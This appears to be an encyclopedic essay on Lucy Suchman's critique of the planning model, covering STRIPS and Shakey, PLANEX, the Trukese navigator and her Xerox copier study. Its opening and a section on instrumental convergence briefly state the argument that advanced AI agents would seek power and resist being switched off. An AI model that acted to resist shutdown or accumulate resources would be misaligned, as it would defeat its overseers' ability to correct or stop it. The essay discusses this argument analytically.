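# Situated Action and Plans: A Critique of Goal-Directed Models of Agents

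## The planning model of action and the argument about convergent means

Situated action is the view that what people do depends in essential ways on its material and social circumstances, however carefully they planned it. The term comes from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, who used it in the 1980s to argue that people improvise, using plans as one resource among others. She was criticizing the planning model, the view that an agent acts purposefully by forming a plan and then executing it. Most artificial intelligence researchers held this view at the time, and Suchman noted in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) that traditional philosophers of rational action and many behavioural scientists had long taken it for granted.

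The dispute began in psychology and the design of machines that people could talk to. It also bears on a more recent argument that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek power and resist being switched off. That argument starts from an agent that has a goal and chooses means to achieve it, and the planning model is one account of such an agent.

### Plans as programs for the organism

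The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram gave the planning model its most influential modern statement in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. Behaviourists explained what an animal does by links between stimulus and response. Edward Tolman and other cognitive theorists replied that even a rat has something like a map of its surroundings and acts on that. In the opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram sided with Tolman but granted an objection from one of his critics, Edwin Guthrie. Tolman's theory did not explain why a rat that knew where to find food would go there rather than stay where it was, "left buried in thought". To explain how an animal gets from knowing to doing, they proposed the Plan, which they capitalised to mark a technical sense.

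They define a Plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order in which the organism performs a sequence of operations. The computer scientist Philip Agre, in *Computation and Human Experience*, quotes their hypothesis that a Plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer". It is hierarchical because a large Plan consists of smaller Plans, which consist of still smaller ones, down to steps on the scale of single muscle movements. A creature executes a Plan only when that Plan is controlling what it does, so behaviour that merely matches a plan does not count as executing it.

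An organism can follow a Plan without carrying out its steps blindly. The book's basic unit was a feedback loop called the TOTE, short for test-operate-test-exit. TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* summarises the stock example, hammering a nail. The person tests whether the nail is flush with the surface. If it sticks up, they check that the hammer is raised, raise it if necessary, strike, and test again. The Plan doesn't specify a number of blows; the person keeps hammering until the nail is flush.

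Miller, Galanter and Pribram thought that people don't plan their days in detail, so they let "Plan" cover a rough sketch as well as a complete specification. In their example, someone decides while brushing their teeth to answer a pile of letters after lunch, and leaves the stamps, envelopes and wording until then. On Agre's reading, the agent must still have filled in the details of each step by the time it executes that step.

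In his part of a panel paper, *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), Agre argued that this latitude hid a serious ambiguity. If an agent takes a plan from memory, or builds one, and runs it whole, the plan explains the structure of its behaviour, but the agent is almost entirely inflexible. If the agent instead puts its plan together bit by bit as it acts, it can adapt, but the plan no longer explains the overall structure of the behaviour, because no plan with that structure existed beforehand. The objection is stronger against the claim that Plans explain both structure and flexibility than against the modest observation that people often think ahead.

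### Action as search

Miller, Galanter and Pribram wrote little about where new Plans come from. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose programs proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, explained them as the product of problem solving. They treated a problem as an initial state, a goal state, and a set of operators that each turn one state into another. Solving the problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to the goal state. Suchman had this version in mind when she described the planning model, in which action is a kind of problem solving and the actor looks for a path to a desired state.

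Trying every sequence of actions soon becomes hopeless because the number of sequences grows so fast with their length. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS) reduced the search by using means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operator that would reduce it. If that operator cannot yet be applied, making it applicable becomes a new, smaller problem. For example, a traveller who needs to be in another city has a difference in location to remove. A train would remove it, but boarding the train requires a ticket, so the next problem is to buy one.

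Philosophers have also used the planning model to define rationality. Pollock holds in *Planning Agents* that the ability to make and execute plans is the essence of a rational agent.

### Shakey and STRIPS

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute applied the planning model to a mobile robot called Shakey, which they worked on from 1966 through 1972, according to the project report *Shakey the Robot*. It was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with touch-sensitive feelers, a range-finder and a television camera, and was named for the way the camera shook whenever the cart moved. Fikes and Nilsson recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) that it rolled around a few rooms, recognised boxes and doorways, and pushed the boxes around.

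Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote the planner STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). They first described it in *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) as a combination of GPS and formal theorem proving. The program kept a world model, a list of logical sentences about where things were and which doors joined which rooms. A goal was another logical sentence, and the planner looked for actions that would make it true.

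STRIPS described each action in three parts: the preconditions that must hold before the robot can act, the sentences to delete from the model afterwards, and the sentences to add. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) illustrates the method with two actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU (door, from, to) | Robot is in "from"; the door connects "from" and "to" | Robot's old location | Robot is in "to" |
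| PUSHTHRU (object, door, from, to) | Robot and object are both in "from"; the door connects "from" and "to" | Old locations of robot and object | Robot and object are both in "to" |

STRIPS treats anything not on the two lists as unchanged. This convention avoided the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action does not change. Cordell Green's earlier planner needed separate axioms for such facts, for example that objects stay put while the robot moves.

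The task involves three rooms in a row. Door 1 joins Room 1 to Room 2, and Door 2 joins Room 2 to Room 3. The robot starts in Room 1, and a box is in Room 2. The goal is for some box to be in Room 1.

1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the model and fails. The proof would go through if the model placed the box in Room 1. PUSHTHRU can add that sentence, so STRIPS selects it, with Room 1 as the destination.
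2. The preconditions of PUSHTHRU become the new goal: robot and box in the same room, with a door from there to Room 1. The box is in Room 2 and Door 1 fits. Only the robot is in the wrong place.
3. GOTHRU can put the robot in Room 2. Its own preconditions are that the robot be in some room with a door to Room 2, and these already hold, because the robot is in Room 1 beside Door 1.
4. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the model, which now places the robot in Room 2. The preconditions of PUSHTHRU hold in this new model, so STRIPS applies that too, and the resulting model has robot and box in Room 1. The goal is provable.

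In the finished plan, the robot goes through Door 1 from Room 1 to Room 2, then pushes the box through Door 1 into Room 1. STRIPS chose these actions by reasoning backward from the goal, then computed their effects forward from the start. In harder problems, several actions may be relevant at each point, and the process branches into a tree. STRIPS does all of this planning in the model before the robot moves.

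### Checking the plan against the world

A second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution of the plan, because a robot's wheels slip and doors turn out to be shut. For each point in the plan, PLANEX worked out the smallest set of facts that the rest of the plan needed, which Fikes and Nilsson called a kernel. Comparing the whole state of the world with the state the planner predicted would have been useless, since the two hardly ever match exactly and most mismatches do not matter. The box-fetching plan has three kernels.

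| Kernel | Facts that must hold | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The box is in Room 1 | Stops: the task is done |
| 2 | Robot and box are in Room 2; Door 1 connects it to Room 1 | Pushes the box through Door 1 |
| 1 | Robot is in Room 1, box in Room 2; Door 1 connects them | Goes through Door 1 |

After every action, PLANEX started at the top of this list and worked down until it found a kernel that held. If the robot gets through the door, kernel 2 becomes true and the robot pushes the box. If it doesn't get through, kernel 1 is still true and the robot tries again. If somebody has meanwhile carried the box into Room 1, kernel 3 is true and the robot stops without pushing it.

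But suppose the robot reaches Room 2 and finds that somebody has moved the box to Room 3. No kernel holds, so PLANEX calls the planner again. In the scheme Fikes described in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (1971), STRIPS then treats each kernel as a possible goal, so that a short detour can rejoin the old plan. Here the robot enters Room 3 and pushes the box back into Room 2. Kernel 2 then holds, and the last step of the original plan will complete the task. The later version of PLANEX also left some rooms and doors in the plan blank. A robot that found one door locked could sometimes fill in the blanks differently and go through another room without replanning.

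Fikes traced a longer case in which the robot has to push three boxes together. Its model has one box in the wrong position, omits another and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unlisted box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. When it discovers that two of the boxes are already side by side, it skips a step. At the closed door, it replans and takes a route through a third room. Fikes worked out this scenario on paper and expected the system to handle it, so it is evidence about the design, not about how often Shakey succeeded.

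Suchman wrote that PLANEX monitored the execution of the plan rather than the robot's actual moves, and assumed the robot had done what the plan called for. She was right that PLANEX consulted only the model, and Fikes and Nilsson say that it made no allowance for faulty sensor reports. But her claim that it assumed every action succeeded does not fit the published design, in which Fikes began from the possibility that actions would fail. PLANEX's weakness was that it relied on other parts of the system to update the model.

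As an alternative to all this checking, the system could have made a whole new plan after each step. Fikes and colleagues observed that this would remove many of the difficulties, but they rejected it because it would take too much computation. The robot therefore stuck to its plan partly to save computation. STRIPS also simplified the robot's world by assuming that actions were instantaneous, that only one could happen at a time, and that nothing changed except through the robot's own actions. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson guessed that people might one day call such plans "simple". Most research on automatic planning nevertheless built on the STRIPS framework for many years.

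### Convergent means, and four terms to keep apart

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, a machine whose final goal is to prove theorems and one whose final goal is to desalinate seawater would both make more progress with more electricity, and neither would make any progress after being switched off.

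The thesis mentions goals and means but not plans. Goals and plans are easy to confuse because Shakey had both. A plan is a representation, made before or during an activity, of steps that would lead to some end. The two-step list for fetching the box is one. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances. It is disputed whether the agent must also represent that state internally, as Shakey did with a logical sentence. The wartime servomechanism that Agre describes aimed a gun by repeatedly sensing the target and pushing the barrel towards the point of interception. It succeeded from many starting positions, so by this definition it had a goal, but it had no plan. Agre and Chapman (1988) argue in *What are plans for?* that much richer activity can be organised and goal-directed without any plan. A plan can also exist without serving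 a current goal, as with an itinerary for a trip that nobody now means to take.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent may meet. Unlike a plan, which lists steps in order, a policy has no first or last step; the agent acts according to its current situation. The servomechanism followed a policy. PLANEX's table of kernels comes close to one, but it covers only a few situations and the planner must handle the rest. This similarity has proved useful. A blog post by dillonzchen, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes work for a 2026 conference that used ideas from the 1972 paper to learn policies that beat the state of the art in planning. An agent can have a policy without having a goal, since "act at random" is also a policy.

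A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent which ones an agent prefers and how strongly. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water, and is indifferent between coffee for certain and an 80 per cent chance of tea with a 20 per cent chance of water. Utilities of 1 for tea, 0.8 for coffee and 0 for water describe those preferences, whether or not the person has ever calculated them or planned how to get a drink. Shakey's goal, by contrast, was either true or false of a given state, and it did not rank the states in which it was false.

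An agent may lack a plan and still have a goal, a policy or preferences that a utility function can describe. It is an open question whether predictions that assume an agent with a goal still hold if people and capable machines do not act by executing plans.

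## What Suchman claims about plans and action

Suchman made her case in her 1985 doctoral thesis and the 1987 book based on it. Both report a study of people trying to use a photocopier whose help system her colleagues had built on the planning model. Her argument about action comes before the copier study and draws mostly on philosophy and sociology. She argued that researchers who use the planning model mistake a way of talking about action for what produces it. In her account, people use plans to describe what they are going to do and what they have done, and researchers then conclude that the plans guided their actions.

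### Why a plan leaves so much open

Suchman complained that artificial intelligence researchers used the word "plan" both for a way of analysing behaviour and for the mechanism inside a person that generates it. An observer may be able to describe a shopping trip as a hierarchy of steps, but this does not mean that the shopper had the hierarchy in mind or that it drove each movement. Miller, Galanter and Pribram openly moved from description to mechanism when they wrote that a complete description of behaviour should be able to serve as a set of instructions for it.

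If every movement is produced by a plan at some level of detail, then so is a reflex, and the model no longer distinguishes deliberate acts from involuntary ones. People also act on purpose without planning. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road means to brake, but most of us would say the driver hadn't planned to. A defender of the model can answer that the driver ran a stored routine, but this stretches "plan" to cover almost any readiness to react.

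Suchman's main premise was that plans are vague, and that their vagueness makes them more useful. She took an example from James Allen, who worked on programs that infer people's plans. Someone who wants a light on will usually flip a switch, but in a basement they may have to tighten the bulb, and in an old house they may have to hit the wall. The intention is the same each time and does not determine which of these the person will do. Allen saw this as a gap and tried to close it with a better logical language for describing actions. Suchman thought it explained why people find intentions so useful, since they can decide to turn on the light before they know what is wrong with it.

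To remove all vagueness from a plan, a planner would have to include everything the actor takes for granted. The philosopher Margaret Boden listed what a person must know to buy bread: which bakers are open that day, how to get to the shop, how customers and shopkeepers talk to each other, and how to count out coins. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed storing such knowledge as "scripts", which are standard sequences of action for typical situations such as eating in a restaurant, along with the usual mishaps and their remedies. Suchman objected that such lists always end at an arbitrary point. Nobody had found a rule for where to stop that did not itself require another ad hoc judgement.

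Suchman's evidence was an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students. He asked them to write down a short conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what they and their partners had understood they were talking about. Many students asked how much he wanted. The work grew as he demanded more accuracy and clarity. When he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and complained that the task was impossible. Suchman thought the task had no end because each explanation added new content that also needed explaining, so the students were not working through a finite list.

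The exercise is good evidence that nobody can finish such a list, but weaker evidence about what people have in their heads. A few rules let anyone who can add write out correct sums for ever, and a finite stock of knowledge, combined with some ability to draw inferences, might likewise yield an endless list of assumptions. Suchman preferred a different explanation, which she illustrated with a remark by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. When he dashes out of his office, he does not consciously think that the floor continues beyond the door, but if someone stopped him and asked, he would agree that he had believed it. On her reading, he forms the belief only when asked. Under either explanation, a researcher cannot write every assumption into the plan.

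A person using a plan has to supply whatever it omits. A recipe tells the cook to fry the onions until they are soft, and the cook must judge whether the onions in this pan are soft yet. Adding a definition of "soft" would only give the cook another sentence to apply. Suchman said that instructions rely on an unspoken "et cetera". Garfinkel thought that treating this reliance on judgement as a defect was as foolish as complaining that a building's walls block the view of what is holding up the roof.

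From these premises she concluded that plans neither determine what people do nor adequately describe it afterwards. An account can leave out detail and still be correct, but she also argued that people looking back omit their improvising and keep whatever agrees with the plan.

Suchman argues that a plan is a resource, one aid among others, which its user must interpret in the situation at hand. She rejects the view that a plan is a program, a set of instructions that determines what its user does.

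### Ethnomethodology and the five propositions

Much of Suchman's view comes from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology founded by Garfinkel. Ethnomethodologists study the everyday methods by which people make sense of what others do and make their own conduct understandable. Émile Durkheim had told sociologists to treat social facts, such as norms, as objective things that constrain individuals from outside. On that view, a person recognises the type of situation they are in and does what the norm requires. Garfinkel called the imaginary person in this theory a "cultural dope". He and his colleagues studied juries' deliberations, coroners' work and clinics' selection of patients to find out how people come to treat certain facts as settled and certain norms as binding.

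Suchman treated plans as Garfinkel treated norms. Artificial intelligence researchers regarded the everyday notion of a plan as a rough theory of action that they could make precise. She regarded it as part of what people do, and so as something for a researcher to observe. Her chapter on situated actions sets out the alternative in five propositions, which in plainer words are these:

1. Plans derive from situated action.
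2. People deliberate when something they were doing without much thought becomes a problem.
3. People bring about the shared, objective character of their situations; they do not simply find it there.
4. They do so largely through language, and what a remark means depends on the circumstances in which somebody makes it.
5. People therefore reach understanding afresh on each occasion, using the particulars of the situation, and no fixed stock of shared meanings can do this for them in advance.

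For the proposition that plans derive from action, Suchman drew on the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who distinguished the part of a person that improvises from the part that represents actions before and after they happen. She admitted that this part of Mead's theory was controversial and in some ways incoherent. She supported the claim about deliberation with an example that Dreyfus used to explain Martin Heidegger. A blind man who is handed a cane can report that it is light, smooth and about three feet long. Once he is walking with it, he notices the kerb and forgets the cane. She argued that rules and procedures come up in the same way, when equipment breaks or a beginner needs teaching.

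Her other propositions concern how people understand one another. The linguist John Gumperz recorded a secretary asking a colleague whether she was going to be there for ten minutes. The colleague told her to go ahead and take her break, though the question had not mentioned one. One could write a rule about secretaries who ask such questions near break time, but Gumperz thought such rules too narrow to cover many situations and too loose to predict the replies. Suchman accepted that the colleague had recognised the secretary's plan, but the planning model did not account for how she had done so.

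Suchman did not claim to explain how people direct their actions in a particular context, which she called the outstanding problem. She described situated action as a reformulation of the problem and a programme of research rather than "an accomplished theory". Her case against the planning model is therefore mostly negative, since she identifies what plans leave out but gives no mechanism that supplies it.

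### The two navigators

The preface to the book contrasts two sailors. The European navigator charts a course before he leaves and spends the voyage keeping to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia, begins with an objective. He steers by the wind, the waves, the current, the stars, the clouds and the sound of the water on the hull, and does whatever will get him there. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course.

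Suchman concluded that everyone acts like the Trukese, "however much some of us may talk like Europeans", because nobody fully anticipates the circumstances of an action and the circumstances keep changing. She also saw some truth in two narrower readings, that cultures differ in how their members act and that planning suits some activities, or some levels of skill, better than others. In her thesis she wrote that the essential nature of situated action is Trukese, but in the book she changed "Trukese" to "situated".

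In this account, the Trukese navigator knows his destination before he sets sail and lacks only a charted course. The example therefore concerns how people reach their goals, and it does not support the idea that they discover their goals on the way.

It is also a third-hand account. Suchman quoted it from Gerald Berreman, her thesis adviser, who had summarised a 1964 article by the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. Gladwin had written that Trukese navigation involved no planning, "unless the intention to proceed to a particular island can be considered a plan". He then went to Puluwat, another island in the area, and his 1970 book about it, *East is a Big Bird*, gives a different impression.

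Stahl collected the relevant passages in *Cognitive Processes in Navigation*. Puluwat navigators heard formal lectures on shore and studied diagrams of stars and islands that their teachers laid out in pebbles on the sand. They memorised the special marks for 55 sea routes, some several days long, and learned the details in both directions. A navigator had to be able to recall any single item when he needed it. At sea he held the canoe on course and kept a running estimate of his position.

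Other studies of these islands agree. In *The organization of navigational knowledge on Puluwat*, Riesenberg (1972), who was on the same expedition as Gladwin, described eleven categories of information that navigators learned. They organised ten of these geographically, using metaphors. In one, the navigator imagines himself chasing a fish that keeps escaping from one reef hole to another. Goodenough (2011) describes a mental compass of 32 points, named after stars, on which navigators placed winds, currents, swells, islands and shoals. The University of Alberta's *Week 12 Overheads* describe Satawal, an island due west of Puluwat, as lying "under the setting of Altair", and list an initial course plan and heading as the first phase of a voyage.

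A memorised star course, with the seamarks along the way, represents steps that would lead to some end, so it is a plan that the navigator carries in his head. Hutchins, in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, suggests why outsiders might have missed it. Once out of sight of land, Micronesian navigators imagine that the canoe stands still and the islands move past it, which makes it simpler to relate canoe, islands and stars. European and American researchers kept interpreting the system through the assumptions of their own tradition. A visitor who asked for the canoe's path across a chart would have been asking for something the navigator did not use. Hutchins thinks his own reconstruction is adequate but cannot be sure, because he never sailed with the navigators.

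These findings undermine the contrast between a sailor with a plan and a sailor without one, but they do less to weaken Suchman's view of what plans are for. The Penn Museum's *Traditional Navigation in the Western Pacific* explains that the sailing directions give at best the nearest compass point, that the stars are invisible by day and sometimes by night, and that conditions change with the seasons. The navigator has to adjust what he learned ashore to what he can see. He is using a plan as a resource, and he illustrates this better than the improviser in Suchman's preface. But she also called action "primarily ad hoc", which is hard to reconcile with how much effort the navigators put into memorizing routes.

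The evidence also partly supports the cultural explanation that Suchman passed over. Stahl compared Gladwin's navigators with the steamboat pilots in Mark Twain's memoir of the Mississippi, who memorized about twelve hundred miles of river and judged much of it by feel. Twain's pilots were Americans, so the Trukese way of working is not unique to the Pacific. Stahl attributed the similarity to habits of thought common in traditional societies, which schooling and reading later changed, rather than concluding that everyone works this way.

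### The rapids and the map

In the 1987 book, Suchman added the example of a canoeist about to run a set of rapids. Sitting above the falls, the canoeist may plan to keep left, pass between two large rocks, then work across to the right. Once in the water, they have to rely on skill to respond to the current with each stroke. In the passage Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, the plan's purpose is to put the canoeist in the best position to use those skills.

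The canoe example is fairer to planning than the navigator example, because the canoeist plainly has a plan and benefits from it. It also shows that a plan can make a large difference without determining each movement, since a canoeist who has decided to keep left will meet different water from one who has not. A defender of the planning model could answer that the plan controls the route and lower-level routines control the paddle, which is roughly how Shakey worked. Suchman would have to reply that the division is less clean for people, because a canoeist swept to the wrong side of the rocks must rethink the route while paddling.

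She also compared plans to maps. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it. The traveller still has to work out which bend on the map matches the bend in the road. In *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, Svein (2023) opens a commentary on Suchman's chapter with her conclusion that it would be absurd to think a map controlled the traveller's movements, and that "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions".

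Comparing plans to maps works well for explaining the work of matching a representation to the world. It works less well as an argument about control, because a map shows many possible journeys while a plan picks out one. A plan is more like a route marked on a map. A traveller following the route still has to find the turnings, but the route determines much of what they do.

### Three separate claims

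Suchman's discussion contains at least three claims about purposeful action, and a reader can accept one without the others.

Suchman's best-known claim is that plans do not control action. Her arguments about vagueness, background knowledge and interpretation all support it, as do her examples of the canoe and the map.

Suchman also claimed that people often find their goals while acting. They do not know beforehand, or not in any detail, what they want to bring about. They come across a state of affairs they like and then identify it as what they were after "all along". For example, someone steps into a bookshop to get out of the rain, leaves with a novel, and later remembers having gone in for something to read. Suchman took this idea from Garfinkel and offered little evidence for it beyond its familiarity. Her word "often" allows for exceptions such as the Trukese navigator, who sets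 out with a goal. The bookshop example also shows a limit to the claim, since the person went in with the goal of staying dry.

Her remaining claim is that the purposes observers see in other people's behaviour are partly attributed by the observers. The same behaviour can be described as serving indefinitely many intentions, and people can express one intention in indefinitely many ways. Observers connect behaviour and intention through what Garfinkel called the documentary method, in which they read behaviour as evidence of an underlying purpose and then use that purpose to interpret the behaviour. Suchman cited experiments by Schmidt and colleagues (1978), who asked people to infer the plan behind a series of actions. The subjects tended to settle on a single hypothesis, which affected the actions they noticed and remembered. When an action did not fit, they tried to explain it away before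 giving up the hypothesis. These results show that observers contribute to the purposes they see, but not that the person acting had no purpose.

A few cases show that these can occur separately. Suchman described the Trukese navigator as having a fixed goal but no controlling plan. A shopper may wander about until they notice a flat-packed lamp, then take it home and assemble it, following the leaflet exactly. The goal comes late, but a plan governs much of what follows. Shakey had its goal before it moved and stored it as a sentence in memory, regardless of what observers thought it was doing.

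### Did Suchman deny that people plan?

In the thesis, Suchman treats plans as a constituent part of practical activity, and a canoeist who plans above the falls is doing something sensible. Some readers have wrongly taken her to mean that people do not really make plans, or that plans are useless. The editors of *The New Media Reader*, who reprinted part of her book, added a note that she does not believe plans to be non-existent or ask artificial intelligence researchers to give them up. She wanted researchers to reconsider what plans are. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* correctly describes the book as an account of how action and planning are both situated, since planning is also something people do at a particular time and place.

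Her wording did invite the misreading. In the preface she called plans a "weak resource" and wrote that people invoke a plan's guidance only when pressed to account for how rational they have been. That claim is too strong, because the canoeist in her own example planned before anyone asked for an account. Even the editors who corrected the misreading wrote in the same introduction that, for Suchman, abstract plans are never the primary basis for human action and are more like stories that people in some cultures use to organise it.

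Twenty years later, Suchman added a chapter to the book's second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), responding to "readings both anticipated and unexpected". She had written as an anthropologist, but her publisher marketed the book as computer science, and it became much better known among computer interface designers and cognitive scientists than in her own field. Readers differed over which view Suchman was arguing against. In *On rereading*, for example, Duguid (2013) reads her as opposing the much broader idea that people and computers are fundamentally the same kind of machine, so a computer could in principle do whatever a person can.

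In the second edition, Suchman left the original text almost unchanged and added footnotes about wording that had caused trouble. She thought the argument held as well as it had in 1987, but she summarized it more carefully than in the old preface. She wrote that prescriptive representations, such as plans and instructions, presuppose forms of action that they cannot fully specify. This summary no longer implies that plans are weak or that action is mostly ad hoc.

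### Checklists and countdowns

Suchman's claim that plans do not control action is easiest to believe in the case of canoeing. It should be tested on harder cases, in which people have written out the steps beforehand and expect everyone to follow them.

Surgical teams in many hospitals use a checklist, and it works as Suchman would expect. Before the first cut, the team stops to confirm the patient's name, the operation and the site, and before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of sponges and needles. The list is short and leaves out most of the operation, and its items still need interpreting. A surgeon who has to mention any critical steps must decide which steps are critical for this patient, and if the sponge count is wrong, the team has to work out where the missing one might be.

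But hospitals introduced checklists because skilled people sometimes forget things when left to their own judgement. A surgical team might skip counting the sponges if the list didn't require it. Although the list doesn't determine everything the team does, it is more than a weak resource. Suchman's premises show that a plan alone never settles what a person will do, but not that plans have little influence. Their influence varies from one activity to another.

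Suchman allowed that the planning model may seem at first to fit certain deliberate, instrumental tasks. She moved on because she wanted a single account that would also cover walking across a room and driving a car. That is a reason to look for a better model, but it does not show that the planning model is wrong about the tasks it seems to fit.

In the last moments before a rocket launch, a plan can control action in the full sense that Miller, Galanter and Pribram meant. Computers open valves, start engines and check readings in an order engineers set long before. Nobody has to interpret the instructions, because the engineers also built the circuits and valves that respond to them. They also made the surroundings predictable by specifying the fuel, clamping the rocket to its pad and deciding which readings should stop the sequence. Suchman's claim is about people, and it does not hold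 for every machine. People are still involved in the countdown, though, mostly where the engineers could not foresee everything. If a boat strays into the closed area offshore, someone has to decide whether it is close enough to stop the countdown.

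## The photocopier study

Suchman's study used a large Xerox copier with a computer attached. The computer displayed instructions on a screen for first-time users, and its program used the planning model to interpret what they did in response. Copying looked like an easy case for a program that infers people's purposes from a stored plan. Suchman noted that a copier can do only certain jobs, that the steps of each job mostly have to follow a set order, and that a designer can specify what it takes to complete each step.

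### A copier that computer scientists could not work

Suchman joined Xerox's research center in 1979. About a year later, engineers asked the center for help with a new copier because customers were complaining that it was too complicated. MIT Technology Review's *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (1998) identifies the machine as the 8200, which could feed in pages automatically and print on both sides. Suchman and the computer scientist Austin Henderson set one up at the center and filmed their colleagues trying to use it. In one film, Allen Newell, co-creator of the General Problem Solver, and the linguist Ron Kaplan spent an hour failing to make double-sided copies. An executive who watched the film thought they must have come "off the loading dock".

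Suchman also spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users of the copier, who had only written instructions to help them. They were plainly confused, but so was she, and she decided she needed videotape to work out what was going wrong. For the study in her thesis, she taped people at the research center using the same copier with the new "expert help system" attached. These tapes are separate from the films of Newell and his colleagues. Rooksby points out in *Wild in the laboratory* that people sometimes cite Suchman's book as a field study, although its examples come from a laboratory.

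Suchman called her method "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". She chose tasks that had given new users trouble in real offices, then left the participants to do them. The published excerpts show people making two-sided copies of bound documents, and one- or two-sided copies of loose pages. She did not compare them with a group using written instructions, count how many succeeded, or sort their actions into categories fixed beforehand. She reasoned that a controlled experiment varies the conditions of something researchers can already describe, and she thought nobody had yet described how people fit their actions to their circumstances.

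Her chapter on method does not give the number of participants. The excerpts carry eight tape numbers, but two conversations each appear under two numbers, so the excerpts probably come from no more than six sessions. That few sessions is enough to show that certain misunderstandings occur, but not how common they are.

Suchman encouraged participants to work in pairs but did not require it. Two people sharing a job that one could do alone have to tell each other what they think is happening, and the researcher can listen. In a 1986 conference talk, published much later as *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) compared the result to a "think aloud" protocol, in which a subject speaks their thoughts while doing a task. Conversation arises naturally in a pair, but it is not a direct record of thought. Partners also reassure and correct each other, and someone working alone might have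 tried different things.

### How the program chose its instructions

Suchman describes an expert system as a body of propositions about some subject, in this case the copier, and rules for using them. The user began by filling in a form on the screen with details such as whether the original was bound, roughly how many images there were to copy, how many copies the user wanted, and whether these should be two-sided. The answers became a job specification. Each specification had a plan attached, which the program presented to the user as a series of instructions. The program then interpreted the user's actions on the assumption that anyone following the instructions was following the plan.

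Two-sided copies of a bound document required a plan in two stages. Only the automatic feeder could produce two-sided copies, and it accepted only loose sheets. The user therefore had to lift the feeder, copy the document page by page on the glass underneath to make a loose master copy, and then put the master through the feeder. For each page on the glass, the program used these steps:

1. Set the control panel.
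2. Have the user raise the feeder.
3. Have the user place the page on the glass and slide a small cover over it.
4. Make the copier ready.
5. Have the user press Start. This requires that the panel is set, the feeder is up, the cover is closed and the copier is ready.
6. Complete the printing. This requires that the copier is printing.

Whenever the copier's state changed, the program started at step 6 and worked backward until it found an unmet requirement. Each requirement pointed to the step that would satisfy it. If the copier was not printing, the program went to step 5 and checked the requirements there. If the cover was open, it went to step 3 and displayed the instructions for placing the page and closing the cover. PLANEX had searched its kernels in much the same way, starting from the goal, but to choose a robot's next action rather than what to tell a person.

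The method could adapt to changes. One pair discovered that their original was larger than standard paper, so they went back to the form and asked for a reduction. The document was still on the glass and the cover was still closed, so the program skipped to the instruction to press Start. One of the users had expected this, because a Start button had appeared the last time. But the copier had no sensor for a document on the glass, so the program treated a closed cover as a sign that one was there.

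Later, the same pair had made their loose master, but the pages of their copies came out in the wrong order, so they started the job again. They were still trying to copy a bound document, so they left the original marked as bound on the form. The program displayed the instructions to raise the feeder and start another master. One user thought the machine would continue once it realised that they had already done this. After eight seconds of silence, they tried to trick it by opening and closing the feeder, but the same instruction came back. Suchman notes that the trick would have worked if they had also opened and closed the small cover. Eventually, one of them suggested telling the machine that the document was not bound, and the program moved on to the right plan.

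### Four columns

Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns. The first recorded what users said and did that the copier could not detect, and the second recorded the few actions it could detect, such as closing a cover or pressing a button on the screen. The third recorded what the machine showed the users, and the fourth gave the designer's reason for showing it.

The middle columns contain everything that passed between the users and the machine. The outer columns contain what each action meant to the users and what the designer assumed it would mean. Suchman could read across the columns to find where these meanings diverged. She compared the machine's access to the users' behaviour with looking through a keyhole.

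She also found that users interpreted the screen as they would a conversation partner. They took a new instruction to confirm that their last action was right, and silence to mean that they had not finished. They took a repeated instruction to mean either that they should repeat the step or that they had done it wrong. In at least three sessions, users mistook the whole hinged feeder for the small cover and closed it. This returned the copier to its starting state, so the screen told them to open the feeder again. One pair at first took this instruction for the next step. One of them thought they must have closed the cover correctly, while the other pointed out that she hadn't slid anything and had "just banged it down".

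### The false alarm

Suchman calls it a false alarm when users find evidence of a mistake they have not made. In one example, two users had asked for five two-sided copies of a bound document. They placed the first page on the glass, closed the cover and pressed Start, and one sheet came out. This was correct, because the first stage makes a single master.

The screen then displayed an instruction to slide the cover back and remove the original. As one user began reading this aloud, her partner looked at the output tray and remarked that the machine had made one copy. The first user went on reading, and the partner said that they were supposed to have five. The first user looked at the tray, then at the screen, and asked whether they had only got one. After a long pause she asked, "What do we do then?" Both studied the screen, which still showed the same instruction.

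That instruction was the right next step in the plan, but the users wanted to know how to correct a failure. The program had no access to what they had said, and the plan required a single copy at this point, so nothing prompted the program to offer help.

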